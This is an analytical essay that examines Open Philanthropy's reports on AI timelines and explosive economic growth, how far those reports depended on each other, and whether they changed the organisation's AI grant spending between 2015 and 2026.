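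Davidson accepted that resistance could cause long delays. But he argued that explosive growth would require only one region to let AI automate its economy, because others would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy. If a region with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in about 20 years. This assumes the region could get the chips, energy and raw materials it needed, some of which other countries might refuse to sell.

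Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that governments could slow AI down by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or using intellectual property law to keep data from developers. The researchers expected such controls to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cited England, which tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machines. Smugglers frequently got workers and machines out between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

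The English example is only partly relevant, because England was trying to stop foreigners from getting machines they badly wanted, whereas Jones was worried about societies that limit their own use of machines. The poor countries in Jones's argument are better evidence. Bad government has kept many of them from using proven technology for generations, even though they would gain enormously from it. Davidson's reply still holds, since it requires only one willing region, but these countries make his claim that others would quickly follow less convincing.

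Even if no law requires it, employers might keep people in charge of important decisions because they can't trust AI systems to do what their users want. Those people would then become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a case in which people still do a quarter of tasks for this reason and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/3. They accepted that this could well prevent explosive growth, though they thought both numbers were pessimistic.

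### Ten years or a hundred?

Jones praised Davidson's report as balanced and clear, but considered 30% growth very unlikely. He objected, among other things, to its use of history. Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Jones replied that such ratios depend on tiny ancient growth rates that nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth seem possible. The reliable fact is that growth rose by about three percentage points.

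Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less. But he argued that an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones did would have dismissed the possibility of 3% annual growth, because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points. This is a fair argument against ruling out 30% growth, but it gives no reason to expect it.

Davidson also suggested that explosive growth could happen with few new inventions. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise 100-fold, and a rise of that size over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. Jones objected that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would fix those. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills was also part of the problem, and that skilled people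 who move to poor countries still earn high salaries there.

Davidson and his reviewers came closest to agreeing on how long the growth might last. Jones found 30% growth extreme if it went on indefinitely, but "more plausible" if it lasted about a decade, which is roughly the length of time in Davidson's definition of explosive growth. But in a later forum comment, Davidson acknowledged that two of the reviewers gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, and said he still disagreed with them.

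### From even odds to conviction

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu rated how likely each of nine objections was to block explosive growth, assuming AI could do most or all human work. They judged five "unlikely" to block it: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI, and statistics that fail to record the growth. They judged the other four "very unlikely": the increasing difficulty of research, a preference for human services, the modest effects of earlier technologies, and the laws of physics.

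Yet Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was only about as likely as not, because small chances of it being blocked add up. If each of nine obstacles had an independent 8% chance of blocking it, there would be a 53% chance that at least one did. The total is lower if the obstacles are related, and they probably are, since very capable AI that is good at getting around one bottleneck will probably be good at getting around others. Erdil and Besiroglu thought any total below 20% was unreasonably low.

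Their work had Open Philanthropy's support and built on Davidson's. Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), considered both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. Korinek had made a related point to Davidson, that patterns in growth data can end for reasons the data don't contain. The largest living things grew from single cells to dinosaurs, and extending that curve would predict animals able to reach the Moon.

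*The Great Inflection?* is a debate that Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy wrote over several months in a shared document, about what would happen once AI could do most of the cognitive work now reserved for people. Besiroglu defended the case for explosive growth, and Clancy took the sceptical side. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy conceded that fairly mainstream growth models imply a dramatic acceleration. He doubted that growth would become ten times faster, but thought it quite likely that sufficiently advanced AI would make it somewhat faster.

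By 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had come to think explosive growth was much more likely than not. The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced them as "convinced we'll see explosive economic growth", although they didn't expect the AI needed for it until 2045 or later. By then they had founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in the answer.

### Newer models

In 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, which models AI development and the wider economy together, much as climate economists model emissions and output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that GATE produced surges in growth more easily than expected and supported much larger investments in AI than people were making. They contrasted forecasts of growth above 30% a year with that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over a decade.

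Charles "Chad" Jones, who devised the equation for research used earlier and commented on Davidson's report, has since applied the bottleneck argument to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The paper uses "weak links" to mean the tasks that hold back the rest of production. According to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor, the paper's fastest scenario supposes that AI brings the pace of Moore's Law to everything, and growth rises to 13% by 2040.

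That would be several times faster than any rich country's long-run growth, but less than half the explosive rate. Bayesian Investor thought automation would come earlier than the paper assumes, and so expected growth of at least 30% by the same date. Both expect AI to speed up growth a great deal, but they disagree about how soon machines will take over the slow tasks. A growth model can't settle that disagreement, because its user has to enter the timing as an assumption.

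AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next ten years range from 0.1% to 30%. By 2035, the difference would come to nearly a quadrillion dollars.

### Looking for early signs

Some studies have found sizeable productivity gains among white-collar workers who use AI, according to Understanding AI. But people who do some of their tasks faster, such as programmers, don't necessarily finish much more work.

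AI would raise coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30% if coding originally took a little over a third of the time needed for each release and the rest of the work got no faster. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise only about 56% above their original level.

Benjamin Jones would predict a gap of this kind. If downloads rose less than releases, that would also fit the argument about demand, since people have only so much use for new apps.

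Even so, such a gap would be weak evidence about AI that replaces most workers, because both the bottleneck argument and Davidson's imply modest gains while developers still decide what to build and check the results. If AI took over those tasks too, releases could rise much faster, though downloads might not.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, devised tests for whether computers were leading towards explosive growth. He reasoned that signs such as a rising share of income going to the owners of capital should appear before output takes off. Using US data up to 2014, he found that five of seven tests pointed away from an explosion. The other two pointed towards one, but not until around 2100. Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040 as a result, but hardly changed them for the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data end before the rise of large language models,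 so repeating the tests with current figures would be more informative than another year of GDP data.

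## How independent were the reports, and could they have changed the view?

Open Philanthropy's reports were only partly independent. They were written by colleagues who commented on each other's drafts and reused several numbers from earlier reports. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each report could have gone wrong separately.

### Numbers that passed between reports

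In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in FLOP/s mainly because Cotra's model needed estimates in that unit. He called this focus a key limitation, since memory and the speed of moving data matter just as much. Cotra's model therefore influenced the question he studied, and she then used his estimate as one of its inputs.

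Davidson drew on both of them, and on Roodman.

| Work | Used in | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Cotra's draft | The brain's computing power |
| Carlsmith | Davidson's prior | The same figure, for the lifetime rule and the late start-times |
| Cotra | Davidson's prior | The computation in evolution, the price of computing, future training budgets |
| Roodman | Davidson's growth report | The long-run growth data and the model fitted to them |
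| Cotra | Davidson's growth report | The definition of transformative AI and the dates to test |
| Davidson's prior | Davidson's growth report | A second estimate of when human-level AI will arrive |

The last two rows affect how to read the growth report's headline estimate of an "at least 10%" chance that AI causes explosive growth this century. Davidson multiplied two probabilities to get this figure. He estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause such growth.

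The first number lies between his prior, which gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100, and Cotra's 80%. If the second step has a one-in-three chance, the prior alone would give less than 7%, and Cotra's figure up to 27%. The 10% therefore already depends on a view about timelines, so using it as evidence for that view would be circular.

### How much the shared numbers mattered

Davidson's prior for 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted computation, for a simple average of 9%. Before he added the biological quantities, the computation figure was about 10%, which would have made the average 7%. Even that version uses Cotra's prices and budgets. Without computation, the average is 6%, so about a third of the 9% depends on his colleagues' work.

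The effect is similar in Davidson's final method, which also allows for AGI being impossible and gives less weight to rules that expected it sooner. If the weight on computation is split equally between the other two rules, the estimate falls from 7.5% to about 5% for 2036 and from 20% to about 16% for 2100.

An error in a shared number doesn't affect every result equally, though. Suppose the brain needs a hundred times more computing power than Carlsmith thought, and the figure for evolution rises by the same factor. Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 then goes up by about 0.3 percentage points. His evolution rule assumes that training runs below a certain size could not have produced AGI, so if that size is larger, fewer past failures count as evidence against AGI by 2036.

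The brain estimate matters a great deal to Cotra's dates and very little to Davidson's result, even though both used it. If training needs a hundred times more computation, the price of computation would take about 17 years to fall enough to make up the difference. This assumes the price halves every two and a half years, the rate Davidson took from Cotra for the years after 2036.

### What would have counted against Cotra's dates

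Davidson wrote the growth report to find out whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's dates as too early. Strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would have been such a reason.

A long record of steady growth wouldn't be enough without a convincing explanation of why growth stays steady, one that would hold even if machines could do people's work. Davidson looked at the models economists use for forecasts to 2100 and struggled to find a convincing theory that implied steady exponential growth.

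The closest thing to an adverse result was the survey of economists who all expected slow growth. Bell curves fitted to their answers gave explosive growth far less than a 1% chance. Davidson had doubts about their expertise and the data they saw, and noted that they had no chance to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. These criticisms are fair, but they also mean that expert opinion at the time could hardly have counted against Cotra.

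Finding no good reason to dismiss a forecast gives it some support, but how much depends on how likely such a reason was to turn up. To use invented figures, suppose someone gives transformative AI a 60% chance this century and would cut that to 20% if the economic evidence turned out to be strongly against it. If they thought there was a 25% chance of such a finding, its absence should raise their estimate to about 73%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 60%. If they thought the chance was only 5%, their estimate should rise to just 62%. The growth report therefore supports Cotra's forecast only to the extent that it could realistically have gone against it.

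Davidson also found some positive support for explosive growth in economic models that predict it once machines can replace workers. These models are evidence about how such AI would affect the economy, but not about when anyone will build it.

### From 20% to 80%

The growth report describes Cotra's probabilities as "broadly consistent" with expert surveys and with plausible priors. Davidson's own prior is the obvious one to compare with Cotra's probabilities. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), written for a contest in criticising influential arguments, collected Cotra's best guesses and the ranges she thought defensible.

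| | Davidson's prior for AGI | Cotra's estimate for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036, central | 8% | 18% |
| By 2036, range | 1–18% | 2–45% |
| By 2100, central | 20% | 80% |
| By 2100, range | 5–35% | 60–90% |

The claim holds up well for 2036, where the ranges overlap and Cotra's best guess equals the top of Davidson's range. But for 2100, her lowest figure is 25 points above his highest.

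Odds show more clearly how much evidence it would take to close the gap. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so someone who starts from Davidson's prior needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 16. For 2036, multiplying the odds by about 2.5 is enough.

The best defence of "broadly consistent" is that a prior is only a starting point. Davidson deliberately left out almost everything known about AI systems, and evidence about them should move the estimate. A factor of 16 is large but not unreasonable. For example, a positive result from a medical test that detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people multiplies the odds of disease by 16.

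Part of the gap also comes from how Davidson built the prior. AGI is usually harder to achieve than transformative AI, so its probability should be lower. He also assumed that the largest training budget would stop rising after 2036. His formula works badly when there is a point by which success is nearly certain. He gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run matched all the computation in evolution, though he acknowledged that a reader might find 90% more reasonable.

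The defence works only if the evidence is new, and the prior had already used some of Cotra's numbers. This is a minor problem, because without computation Davidson's method gives 16%, and from there the odds have to rise by a factor of 21 instead of 16.

It is harder to show that Cotra's model is strong enough evidence. To multiply the odds by 16, her result would have to be 16 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives this century as in one where it doesn't. But chips would get cheaper and the brain would be the same size in both worlds. Her result is evidence for the first world only if enough computation is most of what AGI needs, which a sceptic would dispute. The numbers for 2100 are therefore "broadly consistent" only in the weak sense that a reasonable person could get from one to the other.

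In the blog post accompanying the report, Davidson gave both the 80% and the 20% figures and described them as consistent with the predictions of AI practitioners, citing a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Slight differences in definitions and wording might explain how the survey could fit both figures, but if it does, it doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Karnofsky's synthesis

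By 2021 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and he used the reports in a series of blog essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He gave his conclusions in *AI Timelines* (2021). The table compares them with the three sources that gave probabilities for particular years.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
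| Cotra | 18% | Over 50% | 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

A simple average of the three sources is 57% for 2100 and around 40% for 2060, each about ten points below Karnofsky's figure. He didn't publish weights, but he listed only the survey and Cotra's draft as probability estimates. He used Davidson's prior instead to judge how strong the case for early AI needed to be.

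In practice, Cotra's draft was the main source. The survey was the only one of the three sources from outside the organisation, and Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers who answered it hadn't thought hard about the question. He compared relying only on AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different skill. A similar worry applies to Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and also forecasts when AI will arrive.

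*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* found that he had reported his sources accurately and that his forecast was reasonable given those sources. It recommended that he explain the weights, and noted that six of the nine works he linked were Open Philanthropy's own. Its main test was to fit curves to the same three sources and compare the results with his numbers. This is a good way to check whether he misread the sources, but it would not reveal a mistake they share.

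### How strong did the case have to be?

Many people at first find Karnofsky's forecast too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky admitted that he had first reacted the same way, and he tried to work out what might justify that reaction.

The simplest reason to doubt that this century is the most important is that there are many centuries and only one can be. If humanity's future is as long as its past, the chance for any given century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky claimed 15–30% for this one. He replied that technological civilisation is very young, and that centuries near its start are more likely than most to be decisive. If there is a 10% chance that people will found a stable civilisation across the galaxy in the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive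 one. He accepted that this figure was still about a hundred times lower than his claim.

He then turned to Davidson's prior, which gave 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He called these estimates lower than his own "but not much lower", and concluded that the case for early AI didn't face "an enormous burden of proof". "Not much lower" understates the gap for the later dates, since getting from Davidson's figures to his own takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 7 for 2060 and 8 for 2100. His conclusion is more accurate, because those factors are small compared with a factor of a hundred, and reaching 10% for 2036 takes almost no extra evidence.

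Karnofsky took the steadiness of recent growth more seriously, writing that it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. He answered that growth had accelerated over most of history, and that Roodman's model implied an explosion between 2043 and 2065, not far from his own dates. He used this only to argue that such a change would not be unprecedented. The similarity of the dates still means little, because Roodman's data contain nothing about AI. The range Karnofsky gave for the model also began at its median, so it left out the earlier dates.

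Economic history and the prior could therefore reduce how much evidence the case for early AI needed, but Karnofsky had to get that evidence from the survey and Cotra's report.

### The people behind the reports

Apart from those who helped with the website, eight people appear in the acknowledgements of Carlsmith's report and both of Davidson's: Beckstead, Cotra, Garfinkel, Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Zachary Robinson, Roodman and Carl Shulman. Carlsmith and Davidson also commented on each other's work. In the growth report, which examined Cotra's dates, Davidson thanked her for "extensive guidance and support throughout". Karnofsky had prompted that report and later cited it to defend his own forecast.

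Colleagues can also influence one another without sharing a number. Davidson sometimes used his sense of a reasonable probability of AGI to limit the inputs to his formula, and he adjusted the two to fit each other. This is sensible when the inputs are very uncertain, but it makes a shocking answer less likely, and a person's sense of what is reasonable comes partly from the people around them.

The eight did not always agree. Garfinkel wrote the main critique of the idea that growth had always been accelerating, and Roodman criticised Cotra's method in April 2020, before she released her draft. Cotra's report considers several ways of estimating the computation that training would need, and averages their probability distributions. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post announcing that his review had become public, quotes his objection that the methods all measure the same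 quantity. He argued that she should therefore multiply the distributions and rescale the result.

Averaging the methods' distributions gives a very different result from multiplying them. Suppose one method gives a bell curve centred on 10²⁸ FLOP and another gives an equally wide curve centred on 10³⁶. Averaging the curves keeps both peaks, while multiplying them gives a single peak at 10³², an amount that may be very unlikely under both methods.

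Commenters on the post replied that Cotra's methods were rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI would be like, and that only one could be right. If so, averaging them is correct. Multiplying them would also require their errors to be independent, but methods that start from the same estimate of the brain's computing power will share its errors.

### Outside reviewers

According to Karnofsky, machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's draft, economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, and academics who work on probability and related subjects reviewed his prior. Open Philanthropy published these reviews. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and published notes from many of the conversations, but the organisation didn't yet have a process for publishing reviews. Nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's model, although much of its analysis reappeared in the growth report.

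Publishing the reviews was a safeguard. Readers can see that Benjamin Jones considered 30% growth very unlikely and that Halpern wouldn't bet on the prior's conclusions, and they can read Davidson's replies. Few organisations publish such direct criticism of the research behind their own spending.

Carlsmith warned that he hadn't tried to find a representative sample of experts. Some of those he interviewed had a professional or social connection to him, sometimes a few steps removed, and he thought the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates of the brain's computing power. Lower estimates suggest earlier AI in Cotra's model.

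Expert review also came late. A commenter familiar with the programme recalled that each investigation took more than a year and ended with a long round of review before publication. Reviewers could still correct an argument or disagree with its conclusion, but the organisation had already chosen the question and the method.

Karnofsky described the effort as something like an attempt to disprove the "most important century" hypothesis. At first he and his colleagues could not state the arguments clearly enough for anyone to refute them, so they wrote the reports and paid for outside reviews. In his view the hypothesis survived, and he came to believe it more strongly. But he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, almost exactly what he had said in 2016.

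He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, too homogeneous and too insular, but thought it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field of experts. He compared the situation to the early days of COVID-19, when the evidence was there but institutions weren't used to acting on anything like it. This is a good reason to act on an uncertain estimate, but the estimate still came from an insular discussion.

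### Paying for disagreement

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on two questions, including the probability of AGI by the start of 2043. It defined AGI as AI that could be trained quickly and cheaply to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records $225,000 in prizes for six entries.

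Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for an essay on timing. They argued from long-term interest rates that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be far richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so rates should have risen if investors expected transformative AI, and they hadn't. The earlier reports lacked this kind of evidence, which comes from the decisions of millions of people who don't rely on Carlsmith's or Cotra's work. But it only shows what investors believe, and they may be wrong.

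Another contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, posted by Ted Sanders, contradicted Karnofsky's estimate even more directly. It did not win a prize.

Open Philanthropy also awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on the risks of human extinction, calling its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It hadn't paid for running the tournament, but by the time of the award it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

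Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that all the contest's money had predictably gone to critics who argued for later AI or lower risk. The first prize on timing and the tournament prize both fit that description. So does the other first prize, which went to Quintin Pope for an essay disputing an argument that AI would suddenly become dangerous.

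Yudkowsky also treated Cotra's median, about 30 years away, as the organisation's position. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the reports had disagreed. Davidson's prior implied much later dates than Cotra's, while his 2023 report on how quickly AI might improve once it could help with research implied much earlier ones.

Another commenter argued that the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had not leaned towards Open Philanthropy's views, because they would then have expected faster progress, as its staff did. The commenter's simpler explanation for their low forecasts was that most of the world had greatly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. That could also explain the prize results, since most outside criticism would then have argued for later dates, whoever chose the winners. The superforecasters' predictions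 were more independent of Open Philanthropy than anything its own researchers wrote, but they were much too low. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, and by 2026 the most expensive known run had already cost several times the 2030 figure.

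## Did the reports change where the money went?

The reports probably had little effect on where the money went. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority four years before the first report came out, and its AI spending took off only in 2025, four years after the last one. When its leaders explained the growth, they mentioned swings in their main donors' wealth, the collapse of another large funder, a bigger field to fund and progress in AI, but not the timelines research.

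Public letters don't record everything that influences a budget, though, so the reports may have had effects that nobody wrote down.

### Counting the AI grants

No single set of figures covers 2015 to 2026, and the available ones count different things. Open Philanthropy's database lists each grant under the year it was awarded, even if the money is for five years of work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an outside tally based on that database and updated in January 2025, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding since 2017 at $336 million, or 12% of the organisation's giving. The tally covers work on the risks of very advanced AI and omits grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, to avoid counting them twice.

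The organisation's own recent figures are broader. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in 2024 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training researchers and starting new organisations. Technical safety research alone received $46 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). An outside projection on Longterm Wiki was only $10.8 million, because it left out work on testing what AI systems can do and was based on an incomplete year.

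The database has also become less complete. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those other donors supplied about 15% of the total in 2024. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, another outside tally, thought the database might lack as much as half of the 2025 grants for catastrophic risks.

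The table combines these sources with the annual reviews, which list AI grants for 2019 to 2021 but give no total. The 2024 total comes from Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving*. Most totals are minimums, so the shares calculated from them are upper limits.

| Year | All giving | AI giving | AI share | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over $170 million | $55 million (one grant) | Up to 32% | Grant for a new centre at Georgetown University, awarded in January 2019 |
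| 2019 | Over $200 million | No total | – | Worldview investigations announced |
| 2020 | Over $200 million | No total | – | Reports by Roodman, Carlsmith and Cotra |
| 2021 | Over $400 million | No total | – | Davidson's two reports |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | $62 million (technical safety, without evaluations) | Up to 10% | Donors' assets halve, FTX collapses, OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | $46 million (AI safety) | Up to 6% | Review of the split between causes; calls for proposals on testing AI and studying its effects |
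| 2024 | Over $650 million | $168 million (broad measure) | Up to 26% | First call for proposals on AI governance |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million (broad measure) | Up to 35% | $40 million call for technical safety research |
| 2026 | No total yet | Over $1 billion expected (broad measure) | – | Largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million |

The increase from 6% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 is probably mostly due to the change of measure. Technical research alone made up about 7% of giving in 2024 and up to 16% in 2025, so the clearest increase came in 2025.

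Biosecurity is the organisation's other main focus within catastrophic risk. By mid-2024 it had given over $200 million to biosecurity and over $370 million to AI, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Open Philanthropy*. Funding for both has grown quickly since then. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

### Decisions that came first

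Open Philanthropy began funding AI work in 2015. When Karnofsky argued the next year for making it a priority, he relied on his 10% estimate and on his judgement that far too little work was going on and that a philanthropist could help.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated global spending on AI safety that year at about $9 million, so by that estimate the full grant was larger than the field's spending for the year.

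An even larger grant followed in January 2019, when Good Ventures awarded $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy counted the grant in its review of 2018, and it made up as much as 32% of that year's giving. This one grant, made 17 months before Roodman's report, gave AI about as large a share as it had in 2025. The grant covered five years, so it averaged $11 million a year.

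In his review of 2019, published six weeks before Roodman's report, Karnofsky repeated that more than half of all available money would quite likely go to long-termist causes, which included biosecurity as well as AI. Drafts of three timelines reports were well advanced by then, and colleagues had presumably seen them. But the OpenAI and Georgetown grants came before Karnofsky had announced the research programme.

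### Where the extra money went in 2021

The year 2021 is an obvious one to check for whether the reports moved Open Philanthropy's money into AI, because its total giving roughly doubled, from over $200 million to over $400 million. Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that almost all of the increase went to charities recommended by GiveWell, which received $300 million, up from $100 million.

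In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed the timelines reports but tied no spending decision to them. He wrote only that Roodman's "may help inform future funding priorities". In the same period, two other staff members built a model of how fast to spend money on causes with near-term benefits, and Karnofsky wrote that it informed the decision to give GiveWell's charities $100 million in 2020.

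AI grants grew unevenly between 2015 and 2021. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year on average, after adjusting for inflation. The correlation was 0.65 across only seven yearly totals, and a trend at least that strong, up or down, would appear by chance about one time in nine.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that grants for catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, when the reports appeared. This is weaker evidence for the reports' influence than it looks, because the comparison depends on an unusually low starting point. Open Philanthropy gave about $650 million in 2022, including $350 million for GiveWell's charities, which leaves around $300 million for everything else. For a sevenfold rise, the 2019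 figure can't have been much above $43 million, so it must leave out the $55 million Georgetown grant. Including that grant would make the rise threefold at most.

Even a threefold rise is large. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger attributed it to the supply of good projects. Through 2022, about 30% of the organisation's funding had gone to long-term causes. He wrote that the size and number of opportunities had been the main limit, but that those fields had since matured enough to use more money.

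That explanation fits what staff had said earlier. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance grants, wrote in 2020 that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by giving an advantage to less careful countries. He could not have resolved that question with a better estimate of when AI would arrive. Berger and Oehlsen quoted his passage in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* to explain why the early grants went mainly to research institutions and training.

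### A crash, a bankruptcy and a chatbot

In the autumn of 2022 Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between global health and catastrophic risks. Its available assets lost about half their value that year, partly because Meta's share price fell. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the Future Fund, a new and fast-growing funder of work on AI and pandemics. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, probably too late to have prompted the review, but ChatGPT did affect the result.

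The bankruptcy at first slowed Open Philanthropy's own giving. Karnofsky paused most new longtermist funding commitments because more applicants would be competing for less money. Two months later, he ended the pause and raised the standard for grants (Karnofsky 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*).

FTX's charitable foundation had given away only $160 million by September 2022, according to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, and the Future Fund had promised around $32 million to AI safety. The loss of expected future giving mattered more. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. When that money was no longer coming, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

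Open Philanthropy usually assumes that each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. Under that assumption, halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar, because the best projects lose their other funders. This gave Berger a reason to spend more on AI even if nobody had changed their mind about when it would arrive.

The fall in assets also favoured catastrophic risks over global health, though less obviously. A funder with less money has to raise its minimum standard and reject grants it would previously have made. Many global health grants were only slightly above the old standard, so raising it excluded a lot of them. Grants for catastrophic risks varied more, and many of the best were far above it. The organisation cut its planned support for GiveWell's charities to $100 million a year, and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over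 the next few years.

Berger also wrote that amid the surge of interest in AI, governments were holding summits and setting up safety institutes, which made progress look more feasible. Few other philanthropists had joined in, however. Some of his colleagues had already expected breakthroughs like the recent ones, but he wrote that the rapid advances had raised his own estimate of how much AI would change the world.

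This is a documented change of mind about AI, and Berger attributed it to events. The plan to double spending hardly required a change of mind anyway, because he estimated that the supply of grants good enough to fund had been growing by about 50% a year, which would double it in 21 months.

### The rise since 2025

Spending shifted more slowly than the plan suggests. Berger reported that catastrophic-risk grants had not increased much in 2023, when the organisation was focusing on hiring. According to data on Longterm Wiki, technical safety grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023.

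In March 2025 Berger wrote that spending on technical safety had been too slow. He blamed difficulty in hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said that staff had been slow to notice that better AI was making the research more useful. The organisation formed a new team, asked for proposals and simplified its approvals. Technical safety grants rose 3.4-fold, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, while the rest of the broad AI measure grew 1.6-fold. Growth was therefore fastest where the organisation had removed a particular obstacle, which is hard to explain by a general belief that AI would come sooner.

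At this point Open Philanthropy did include beliefs about timing in its published reasons. It called it an open question whether shorter timelines meant that Good Ventures should spend much faster. A year later, in the Coefficient Giving letter, Berger admitted that people with short timelines had predicted events better than he had. He had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and each year had half expected progress to slow down. The reports had evidently not resolved these doubts for Berger, who had been co-chief executive or chief executive since June 2021.

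The head of AI and biosecurity grants gave similar reasons for the 2026 expansion. She said timelines at Coefficient Giving had shortened because of better models, AI systems that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her own daily use of AI. One new team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Decisions are also faster. A $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly half the outside tally's total for all AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024.

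Yet AI is not the only cause with much more money.

| Cause | 2024 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommended charities | $87 million | $1 billion committed | 11 times |
| AI, broad measure | $168 million | Over $1 billion expected | 6 times |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | Over $150 million so far | 5 times |

Shorter timelines can't fully explain this pattern. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations, partly from fortunes made in the AI boom, and wants charities to be ready to use them. It described the $1 billion for GiveWell's charities as a one-off surge for that reason. If AI also receives exactly $1 billion in 2026, its share of all giving will be below 47%, despite the sixfold rise.

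### How far should a probability move a budget?

AI grants did not jump after the reports. Staff could have taken the reports seriously and still changed the budget very little, so the lack of a jump is only weak evidence that they ignored them.

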